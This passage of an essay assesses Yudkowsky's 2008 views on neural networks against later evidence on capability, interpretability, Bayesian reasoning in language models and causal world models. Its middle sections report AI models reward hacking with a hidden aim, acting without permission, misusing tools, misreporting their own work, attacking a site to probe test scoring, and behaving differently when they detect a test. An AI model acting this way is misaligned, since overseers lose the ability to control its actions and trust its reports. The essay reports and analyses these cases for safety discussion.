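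In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether programs can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released its latest test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

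These systems still fail at work that good researchers can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The foundation behind the ARC test doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and people will keep arguing about the term. Still, a reader of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* in 2008 would not have expected neural networks to get this far by 2026 with so little understanding behind them.

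### How big a computer?

The supercomputer plan depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thought estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 were reasonable.

A computer of that size already existed when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. In May 2008, half a year earlier, the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos became the first to perform 10^15 operations a second. Los Alamos scientists soon used it to simulate more than a billion of the brain's visual neurons. The simulation did not produce general intelligence, and Yudkowsky would not have expected it to.

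The networks that did succeed used computers differently. An adult of thirty has lived for about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second their brain has performed about 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 500 times as many. Roadrunner would have needed about 16,000 years for that training. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the ratio drops to about five, and at 10^13 it rises to about 50,000.

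Matching the brain's speed wasn't enough, even with a human lifetime of training. GPT-3, from 2020, used about a third of the computation a brain does in thirty years, and it was far less capable than a thirty-year-old. The difference in text is even larger. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens are at least ten thousand times the number of words a child hears by age thirteen, which is under 100 million. These comparisons aren't quite fair to the networks, because evolution did part of a child's learning in advance. But they fit Yudkowsky's remark that working without insight "makes everything difficult and tedious and annoying". Building networks this way was still possible because companies were willing to pay for the training.

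### Running an algorithm or searching for one

Some of Yudkowsky's readers defend him by arguing that he doubted a different plan from the one modern developers follow. The plan in his essay was to run neural network algorithms on a big computer, as if somebody already had the algorithm for intelligence and lacked only the machine. Modern developers instead use the computer to search for an algorithm. Training starts with random weights that do nothing useful, and after trillions of small corrections the weights carry out procedures that nobody wrote.

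The essay doesn't make this distinction, though it is a good one. Yudkowsky had explained backpropagation three weeks earlier, so he knew that a network learns by adjusting its weights. Anyone in 2008 who talked about running the most advanced neural network algorithms would have meant training as well. The 2012 ImageNet network also searched for its own features, using a method from 1986.

The defence works better if one compares training with Yudkowsky's fifth plan. Like backpropagation, evolution makes small improvements without any understanding, and he accepted that it would work with enough computing power. His mistake would then be about how much computing power training needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. Training Grok 4 took about 200 trillion times fewer. Backpropagation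 needs less computation because it calculates which way to adjust every weight at once, while in evolution each mutation is tested by whether the organisms carrying it survive. Networks also learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved.

A commenter in 2008 had warned Yudkowsky about estimates of this kind. The commenter argued that mixing parents' genes speeds up evolution in proportion to the square root of the genome's length, which makes it a thousand times faster for a genome with a million sites. Yudkowsky answered that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, not on a calculation. That is a reasonable way to estimate the resources evolution needs, but it doesn't show how much a more efficient search would need.

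In 2012 another reader gave the simplest version of the objection to the half of the claim about building, which is that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that people don't understand. People do have to understand the search that finds those algorithms. Yudkowsky could say that backpropagation and the transformer were insights, but they weren't insights into how thinking works, which is what he had asked for.

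### Opaque and analysable

Yudkowsky's other objection was that nobody could count on a good outcome from a machine they didn't understand. Yudkowsky (2008) discusses this at more length in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* than he does in the essay. He says that the user of a neural network "has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions", and that nobody can easily fix this afterwards, because the people who developed the method weren't thinking about safety. He didn't believe that anyone could finish a powerful AI and then add good behaviour to it. In what he called the nightmare scenario, researchers have mature, powerful techniques that can produce a dangerous AI but can't produce a safe one without redoing thirty years of work from scratch.

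This is compatible with his remark in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" that a neural network is "more analyzable" than an expert system, because a person may learn very little from numbers that anyone can read. Someone who read Chinchilla's weights at one per second would finish after about 2,200 years and know little more about why the model gave a particular answer.

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a later passage by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that decision trees and Bayesian networks would be much easier to understand than a complicated neural network. That is probably true when the models are the same size. But a Bayesian network that could write software would need a vast number of variables, and if a program had created them, they wouldn't have English names either.

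Yudkowsky kept this objection after networks began to succeed. *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (Bouchard, 2023) quotes his 2023 TED talk, in which he called modern systems "giant, inscrutable matrices".

### What researchers can see inside

Researchers have made the matrices somewhat less inscrutable. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network whose units were easier to interpret, and traced how those units influenced each other during a single answer. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, units for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". When they swapped in the units for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

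They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of units estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. So a model's explanation of its own work can be wrong even when there is no reason for deception. The team got a satisfying account of how the model produced its output for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of what the network does.

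A test by Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came closer to Yudkowsky's worry. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the program that graded it, and challenged four teams to discover the aim. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The result is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find.

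Researchers can sometimes change a model's behavior as well. In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis*, identified a pattern in the internal numbers of several models that tracks how far each has moved from the role of a helpful assistant. By keeping this pattern within its normal range, they made harmful answers less common when users tried to draw a model into another role. They did not need to know how the model composes its answers.

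None of these methods comes close to giving a complete account. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully to using partial methods that solve practical problems. When some 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's investigators could conclude only that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a test would score them.

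### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

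In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky had described writing software that does what its user means as a major technical challenge. OpenAI faced this kind of problem. A model must push through some obstacles to be useful, but if it pushes through all of them, it will eventually push through one that somebody put there on purpose. Jain said the right balance was hard to find.

OpenAI found the problem by testing the model and didn't know the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. It has also said that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

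One could take this as evidence against Yudkowsky. The tests caught the fault before the public got the model, and OpenAI didn't need a theory of intelligence to run them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. His essay's claim that the builder of a mysterious AI couldn't predict "any kind of positive outcome" is too strong, since developers predict correctly every day that a model will translate a letter or find a bug.

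Tests can miss rare but serious failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A million users a day could still see 300 failures, and a single failure may do serious harm if the model has access to a hospital's records or a power grid. Making the model more capable doesn't reduce this problem, and it could make each failure more harmful. So the success of neural networks has done almost nothing to weaken Yudkowsky's claim about outcomes, though it greatly weakened his claim about building AI.

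The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a language model, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active when the model recognised an artificial test. Suppressing these patterns made bad behaviour more common in some cases. OpenAI's new rewards could teach the next Astra to stay within its limits all the time, or only when someone seems to be checking. Both versions would pass the same tests, so the company could tell them apart only by understanding what the network is doing.

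## Does a language model reason by Bayes' rule?

Looking inside a network could also help to test Yudkowsky's claim that reasoning works to the extent that it does what probability theory prescribes. He put it most boldly in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, posted on 28 February 2008, about nine months before the essays on AI design. If Yudkowsky was right, a language model that predicts text well should behave, at least roughly, as if it followed Bayes' rule, even though nobody writes the rule into it.

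Yudkowsky argues from physics that if a mind starts with no information about some part of the world and ends up with accurate beliefs about it, the mind must have gained information. He thought that doing this without evidence would be as improbable as hot water spontaneously turning into ice cubes and electricity. So the mind must have encountered some evidence and moved its beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes. Any part of its thinking that helps it find the truth "must have at least a little Bayesian structure", however well hidden.

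Yudkowsky expected readers to bring up useful methods that don't look Bayesian, such as regularized linear regression, which fits a line to data but penalises steep slopes. That example supports him, because with the usual penalty, on the square of the slope, the method picks the line that is most probable under Bayes' rule if the errors follow a bell curve and the prior for the slope is a bell curve centred on zero.

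### "You can express anything in C, too"

One commenter objected that anything can be put in Bayesian terms, but a programmer can also express anything in the language C, and that doesn't make the universe a program. Another reader defended the essay by saying that a C program can print "2 + 2 = 5", while Bayes' rule can't turn the right data into garbage. Yudkowsky replied that it can if the prior is wrong. He held that Bayesian structure is necessary for finding the truth but not sufficient.

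The objection works against the essay as Yudkowsky wrote it. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses equally likely and then sees evidence that favours one of them by four to one. Bayes' rule puts the favoured hypothesis at 80%. Someone who moves to 51% or 99.9% has still moved in the right direction, and Yudkowsky requires only that a mind do this with some of its evidence on some occasions. No successful reasoner could fail that test. Yudkowsky saw part of the problem, and warned that knowing a process is Bayesian without knowing how is no more than a password.

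Another commenter pointed out that a person could be born with accurate beliefs supplied by evolution, without inferring anything. A third answered that natural selection is itself a kind of Bayesian updating, and the arithmetic matches. If 10% of a population carries a gene that doubles the number of offspring, 18% of the next generation will carry it. Bayes' rule likewise raises a prior of 10% to 18% if the evidence favours the hypothesis by two to one. Training similarly sets a language model's weights before it reads a prompt, and they stay fixed while it reads. The model could therefore have absorbed a great deal of evidence in training and still be poor at updating on what a user tells it.

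The objection about C can be stated exactly for language models. As in the translation networks, a model's next-token probabilities multiply to give a probability for every possible text. Its prediction after a prompt is therefore the conditional probability of the continuation given the prompt, so even a network with random weights obeys Bayes' rule in this sense.

A test of whether a language model reasons by Bayes' rule has to fix the hypotheses and the prior in advance and compare the model's predictions with the answers that follow from them. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) derives further implications of the claim for prompts that list, for example, repeated tosses of one coin. The order of the tosses shouldn't affect the prediction. Uncertainty about the coin should shrink, typically halving whenever the number of tosses quadruples.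 Tosses that the model generates itself shouldn't change its prediction on average. The order condition is the most demanding, because the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that ignores order in sequences of any length must act like a Bayesian with a prior over coins.

### What training rewards

Suppose a bag holds two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it many times, writes down the results, and repeats this for thousands of sequences. A network trains on the sequences without any information about the bag. After heads, heads, tails, a Bayesian who does know about the bag reasons as follows:

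| | 0.8 coin | 0.3 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of heads, heads, tails | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| Posterior probability | 0.128 / 0.191 = 0.67 | 0.063 / 0.191 = 0.33 |

The probability that the next toss is heads is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.635, or about 0.64.

A network can reach the same number by matching frequencies. Among 20,000 sequences, half from each coin, about 1,280 from the first coin and 630 from the second will start with heads, heads, tails. Of those 1,910 sequences, about 1,024 + 189 = 1,213 continue with heads, which is 63.5%. Bayes' rule is a way to calculate this fraction without collecting the sequences.

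Training pushes the network towards the fraction because, as with translation, the average logarithmic penalty, or log loss, is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. If a fraction p of the sequences continue with heads and the network gives heads the probability q, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The same reasoning applies after any start of a sequence and to any mixture of sources. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra give the general proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025). They note that the proof describes the best possible predictor but doesn't show that any particular kind of network can learn to be one.

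The reward for being exactly Bayesian can also be very small. After heads, heads, tails, three rules for predicting the next toss would earn these average penalties:

| Rule | Probability of heads | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.635 | 0.656 |
| Share of heads so far | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Assume it is the likelier coin | 0.8 | 0.729 |

Training strongly discourages committing to the likelier coin, but at this point it hardly favors Bayes' rule over counting heads. Counting does terribly after a single toss, when it predicts that the coin will always land the same way. A network with limited size and training could easily learn a simpler rule wherever that rule is nearly as good.

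The network's prior also comes from its training data, which may not match the world in which people use it. If someone tosses a fair coin and gets 50 heads and 50 tails, a perfect Bayesian who knows only of the two coins in the bag will favour the 0.3 coin by about 800,000 to one. Yudkowsky warned his defender that a wrong prior produces this kind of garbage.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

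A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the first Bayesian account of in-context learning to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). On that account, the model infers what kind of document the prompt comes from, as the Bayesian above inferred which coin it was, and continues the text accordingly.

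A prompt like this is an odd document, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor would still identify the right kind of document as it saw more examples, as long as each example gave more information about that kind than the odd jumps obscured. The proof assumes the model has learned the training text exactly.

To test real networks, the researchers invented a small language with five sources, each a hidden Markov model with its own patterns of which token follows which. They trained networks on 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens, and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples from one source. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In one setting, with 64 examples of ten tokens each, a four-layer transformer got 60% right and a sixteen-layer one got 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of network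 that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, got 96%.

When the training text came from only one source, extra examples didn't help, because training had never required the network to identify the source. Networks also failed on prompts from five new sources. A Bayesian whose prior gives the true source zero probability would fail in the same way, but so would a network that had only memorised the patterns of five training sources. The experiment measured the networks' accuracy and didn't compare their probabilities with the Bayesian ones, so the results fit the theory but don't test it closely.

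One result from Xie and colleagues fits the Bayesian account badly. They put ten sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and the four-layer transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same examples. Their ideal predictor could be slightly sensitive to order, because each token in the training text depends on earlier ones. But swings this large probably come from the network, which had learned the training text less well than the larger networks had.

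### Networks that imitate a Bayesian

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the log-loss argument into a practical method. The researchers started with a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves for which a formula gives the exact Bayesian answer. They drew random curves from this prior and trained a transformer to predict the height at one point on a curve from some of its other points. On new curves, the transformer's predictions and margins of error were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

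They then also made the smoothness of the curves unknown, which leaves no exact formula. The transformer had a lower log loss than two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other, because it had done the slow computation during training.

In 2025, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published a much larger version, TabPFN, in *Nature*. It was trained on millions of artificial tables and makes predictions from tables such as patient records. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it needed less than three seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours.

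These networks had two advantages over a language model. People chose the prior when they wrote the program that generated the artificial data. People also gave the networks no information about position, so the order of the data couldn't matter. A language model needs that information, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things.

### How exact is it?

Agarwal and colleagues kept position information and measured how closely small transformers match a known Bayesian answer. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with another. After the network has seen 12 pairs, eight answers remain for a new symbol, and a Bayesian gives each a probability of 1/8, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes, too many to memorise. A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

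In a harder task, every sequence began with a description of a new hidden Markov model, and the network had to keep track of the hidden state as it read the observations. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. The error grew gradually, without a jump after the twentieth observation, so the network had probably learned a step that it could repeat. The researchers report that the full sets of probabilities also agreed closely, which matters because different forecasts can be equally uncertain, such as an 80% and a 20% chance of rain.

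They compared four kinds of network, adding a task in which the network has to recall which item went with a given cue:

| Network | Code: error in bits | Hidden state: error in bits | Recall: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, a newer design with a running memory | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain layered network | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

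All four networks were trained on the same log loss. This objective rewards Bayesian prediction, but whether a network achieves it depends on its design and tuning. For this comparison, Agarwal and colleagues used a less specialised transformer of nearly the same size, and its error on the hidden-state task was about 650 times the figure above.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs lack an operation needed for tracking a changing hidden state. This seems to conflict with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose LSTMs beat transformers on a language made entirely of hidden Markov models. The difference is probably because those LSTMs were trained on the same five models throughout, while the ones Agarwal and colleagues tested had to work from the description of a new model each time. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where a network rules out hypotheses or tracks a hidden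 state one observation at a time. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), conjectures that training has this result because attention and the information it retrieves adapt to each other, much as word matches and word probabilities did in the old translation systems.

Transformers have more difficulty matching Bayes' rule as problems grow. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a transformer's predictions were close to the Bayesian ones in varied settings, but less close when the data had more dimensions or came from a mixture with more components. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer came "remarkably close" to the exact Bayesian answer in a test with two, five or ten possible priors. A network of limited size must eventually fail to compute the exact answer as problems grow, unless fast methods exist for the computational problems that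 make exact inference in Bayesian networks hard.

### Beliefs inside a transformer

Matching a Bayesian's answers doesn't show how a network gets them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for a Bayesian's beliefs in a transformer's internal activations.

A source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit shows what they were looking for. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the pattern the source is:

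| Digits seen | What a Bayesian believes about the next digit | Chance that it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equally likely to be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit | 50% |
| 1, 0 | Equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 | 50% |
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random digit | 50% |

The prediction for the next digit is the same in all three cases, but the beliefs differ about later digits. For example, after 0, 1 and any third digit, the fourth must be 0. A network that kept only its next prediction would lose information it needs for later predictions.

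Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a less predictable source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For this source, the points that a Bayesian can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers recorded 64 numbers from the network's last layer for every input and found the weighted sums of those numbers that best matched the Bayesian's beliefs. The resulting points showed the same fractal.

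A flexible enough method can find a pattern in anything, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the weighted sums to 20% of the inputs and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a blob in the middle of the triangle.

They also used a source with 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction of the next symbol, as in the table. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the Bayesian's beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² for distances between next-symbol predictions was only 0.31, so the network's internal states contained information about more than the next symbol.

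This is the best evidence yet for the hidden structure that Yudkowsky told his readers to look for, because it addresses how a network might follow Bayes' rule as well as whether it does. However, the sources were tiny, and finding the beliefs in a network's internal numbers doesn't prove that the network uses them to make its predictions.

### Large language models

Falck and colleagues tested commercial and open models from 2023 and earlier. Their main test uses the condition about imagined tosses, known as the martingale property. In the example with two coins, the probability of heads after heads, heads, tails was 0.635. If the Bayesian imagines that the next toss is heads, the probability of heads on the toss after it rises to 0.722, and if the imagined toss is tails, it falls to 0.484. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each imagined toss, is still 0.635 × 0.722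 + 0.365 × 0.484 = 0.635. If a predictor's average drifts from the original probability, its prediction has changed without evidence, which they call an introspective hallucination.

They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin and had it continue the sequence many times. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, more models left that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

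The models' uncertainty also didn't always shrink at the Bayesian rate as the data grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Some drift proves little, because small chances of error add up over a long sequence, as they do in a long derivation. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by keeping most continuations short and removing outliers.

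A more interesting defence is that coin tosses are rare in web text, so a perfect Bayesian trained on it would suspect that a list of zeros and ones might be computer code, a puzzle or made-up data, where the order does matter. This could explain some of the failures. But the commenter complained about this kind of defence in 2008, because anyone who can choose the prior after seeing the answers can defend any predictor. The defence also wouldn't help the drug company in one of the paper's examples, which has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The company's conclusion shouldn't depend on which missing patient the model fills in first.

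The log-loss argument also covers only part of how companies train the models they sell. Later training rewards answers that people like, and Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be why GPT-3 did better than its successors. Evidence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is consistent with this. Before the later training, the model's confidence in its answers to exam-style questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about ten times as large.

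*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, a 2025 paper by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues, reports more favorable results. It found that language models often start with a biased prior about how a coin behaves but then update on the tosses in a broadly Bayesian way, so most of the error comes from the prior. The two papers can both be right, because a model can respond sensibly to tosses it reads and still drift when it generates long sequences of its own.

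Updating beliefs about people's preferences is closer to what users need. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. Ordinary models improved little after the first round. The researchers then trained models to copy the recommendations of a Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. These models improved from round to round, including with hotels and online shopping. Training models on the user's true favourite in every round worked less well, probably because nobody could have inferred that favourite in the first round, so copying it doesn't teach a model to learn from evidence.

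*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) reported that smaller models trained on artificial texts held contradictory beliefs, and that further training on texts the models had generated gradually made those beliefs coherent. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, in papers such as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, real language models "only partially pass" the tests of order and imagined data. So a transformer can learn to update well, but training it to predict web text doesn't reliably teach it to do so.

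GPT-4 creates a difficulty for the words "to the extent" in Yudkowsky's claim. It was far more capable than GPT-3 at almost everything people used it for, yet it was less Bayesian on the coin test, with GPT-3.5 in between. Yudkowsky could answer that his claim is about each piece of reasoning, not a whole model, and that GPT-4's drifting sequences were worse guesses about the coin. That is a good answer for coins, because the experimenter knows exactly how they produce their results. But when someone asks a language model whether a contract is sound, nobody can list all the hypotheses and their prior probabilities, so nobody can measure how far the model's answer is from the Bayesian one.

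## Does a trained network learn what causes what?

A network could match every probability in the burglar alarm example and still be wrong about what happens when someone presses the test button, because only a causal model predicts the effects of interventions. If intelligence depends on such models, a capable network must either have learned one in training or fail at tasks that need it. Some researchers have tried to prove what any competent agent must know, and others have looked inside small networks to see what they learned.

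### Chocolate and Nobel Prizes

Countries that eat more chocolate tend to have more Nobel laureates per head, with Switzerland at the top. A country's wealth probably explains both. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that correlation alone does not establish causation.

Suppose half of all countries are wealthy. Each wealthy country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of winning many prizes, while poor countries do neither. Suppose instead that chocolate causes prizes. A quarter of countries eat a lot of chocolate, and half of those win many prizes, compared with one in six of the other countries.

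| | Wealth causes both | Chocolate causes prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Much chocolate, many prizes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Much chocolate, few prizes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Little chocolate, many prizes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Little chocolate, few prizes | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Chance of many prizes in a country that eats much chocolate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of many prizes if a government makes everyone eat much chocolate | 1/4 | 1/2 |

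The two models differ only in the last row. A network that learns to predict chocolate and prizes from national statistics gets the same log loss with either model, so training doesn't favor the true one, and more statistics of the same kind won't help. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem. Without assumptions about causes, observations almost never determine all the effects of interventions.

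An experiment would distinguish the two cases. If researchers gave chocolate to countries chosen by coin toss, a quarter of those countries would win many prizes in the first case and half in the second. An agent that acts can run such tests itself. For example, a language model with access to a computer can change one line of a program and see whether the output changes.

Text can also supply causal information that the statistics lack, because people write down what they learned from experiments. A network that predicts the results section of a drug trial report well has learned something about what the drug does, even though its only task was to predict text.

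### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. For example, a scientist could work out that temperature falls with altitude from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, but a language model can get this fact from Wikipedia. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer. Such a model repeats causal facts like a parrot, and it also picks up false ones, since texts can be wrong.

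Their tests are dated, because the newest model they used was GPT-4. One set had 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and OPT, a model from Meta, 20%. GPT-3 got all of them right after seeing a few worked examples, and GPT-4 did so without any. The researchers had published the questions before they tested GPT-4, so it may have seen them in training. They also noticed that some models reached 75% by answering "yes" every time.

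A smaller test is harder to explain away because it used causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have included what a Quab causes, so the model had probably learned a general rule for linking causes, contrary to the conjecture. But this is the Socrates inference again, with "causes" in place of "is". The question supplies the causal facts, and the model only has to combine them.

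The comparison with parrots also seems to underrate what can be learned by reading. Few people have measured the temperature on the way up a mountain, and most of what anybody knows about causes comes from other people. The argument is stronger for questions that nobody has answered in writing, because a model then needs some way to work out the effects of a change it hasn't read about.

### Agents that cope with change

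In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind asked what an agent must know if it keeps doing well when its environment changes. In their setting, an agent observes something, makes a decision and gets a score. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

They proved that if an agent has no regret under a wide enough range of interventions, its decisions alone reveal both the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences the score. If the regret is small, the decisions reveal an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

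The chocolate example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a country will win many prizes. Someone tells it that, with probability q, the judges have been bribed to give the country many prizes, and that otherwise the government will make everyone eat a lot of chocolate. If a is the chance of many prizes after compulsory chocolate, the overall chance is

q + (1 − q) × a

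A perfect agent starts betting "yes" when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 1/3, then a must be 1/4, which is how often countries win many prizes anyway, so the chocolate has no effect. If a were 1/2, the agent would switch as soon as q rose above zero. An observer who sees only the bets can therefore work out what the chocolate does. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole model.

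The theorem places no conditions on how the agent was built or trained, but it makes several other assumptions:

- The interventions include changes to every variable in the environment, even hidden ones, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much knowledge.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
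- The decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines the score. This fits a doctor making a diagnosis but not a car choosing where to drive.

There are also rare exceptions. If a variable changes only how widely the outcomes vary, not their average, it may have no effect on the best decision, so we can't infer it from the decisions. Richens and Everitt thought they could drop the condition about decisions that affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

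It is partly fair to object that the conclusion is close to the assumption, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must know what interventions do. But it isn't obvious that one kind of decision would reveal so much, including the links between hidden variables. The bigger limitation is that no real agent responds correctly to every intervention. Doctors cope with many changes, such as a move to a ward where everyone has had a new drug, but not with every possible one. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned less of the causal model.

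The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit more than one account of what causes what, as the national statistics do, the agent can't learn to cope with all the changes, however large its network is.

### Long plans

A second result concerns agents that pursue many different goals in an environment that doesn't change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have learned to predict the effects of its actions if it can reliably carry out long sequences of steps.

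Suppose a robot is going to push a stiff door 100 times. Before it starts, it can choose to aim for at most k openings or for more than k. A competent robot picks the likelier option, so the k at which it changes its mind shows roughly how often the door opens. The researchers use choices like this to estimate the probability P of each result of each action. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

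√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a 20% probability is off by at most 6 percentage points. With goals ten times as long, the maximum error falls to about 2 points. But for an event with a probability of 0.1%, the error at n = 101 could be almost five times the probability, so even a capable agent may have little information about rare events.

The paper is partly a reply to Brooks, who had argued that a robot needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. His claim could still hold in some cases, because a second theorem shows that an agent whose only goal is the immediate result of its next action can do perfectly well without a world model. Lifting a trapped leg is close to such a case.

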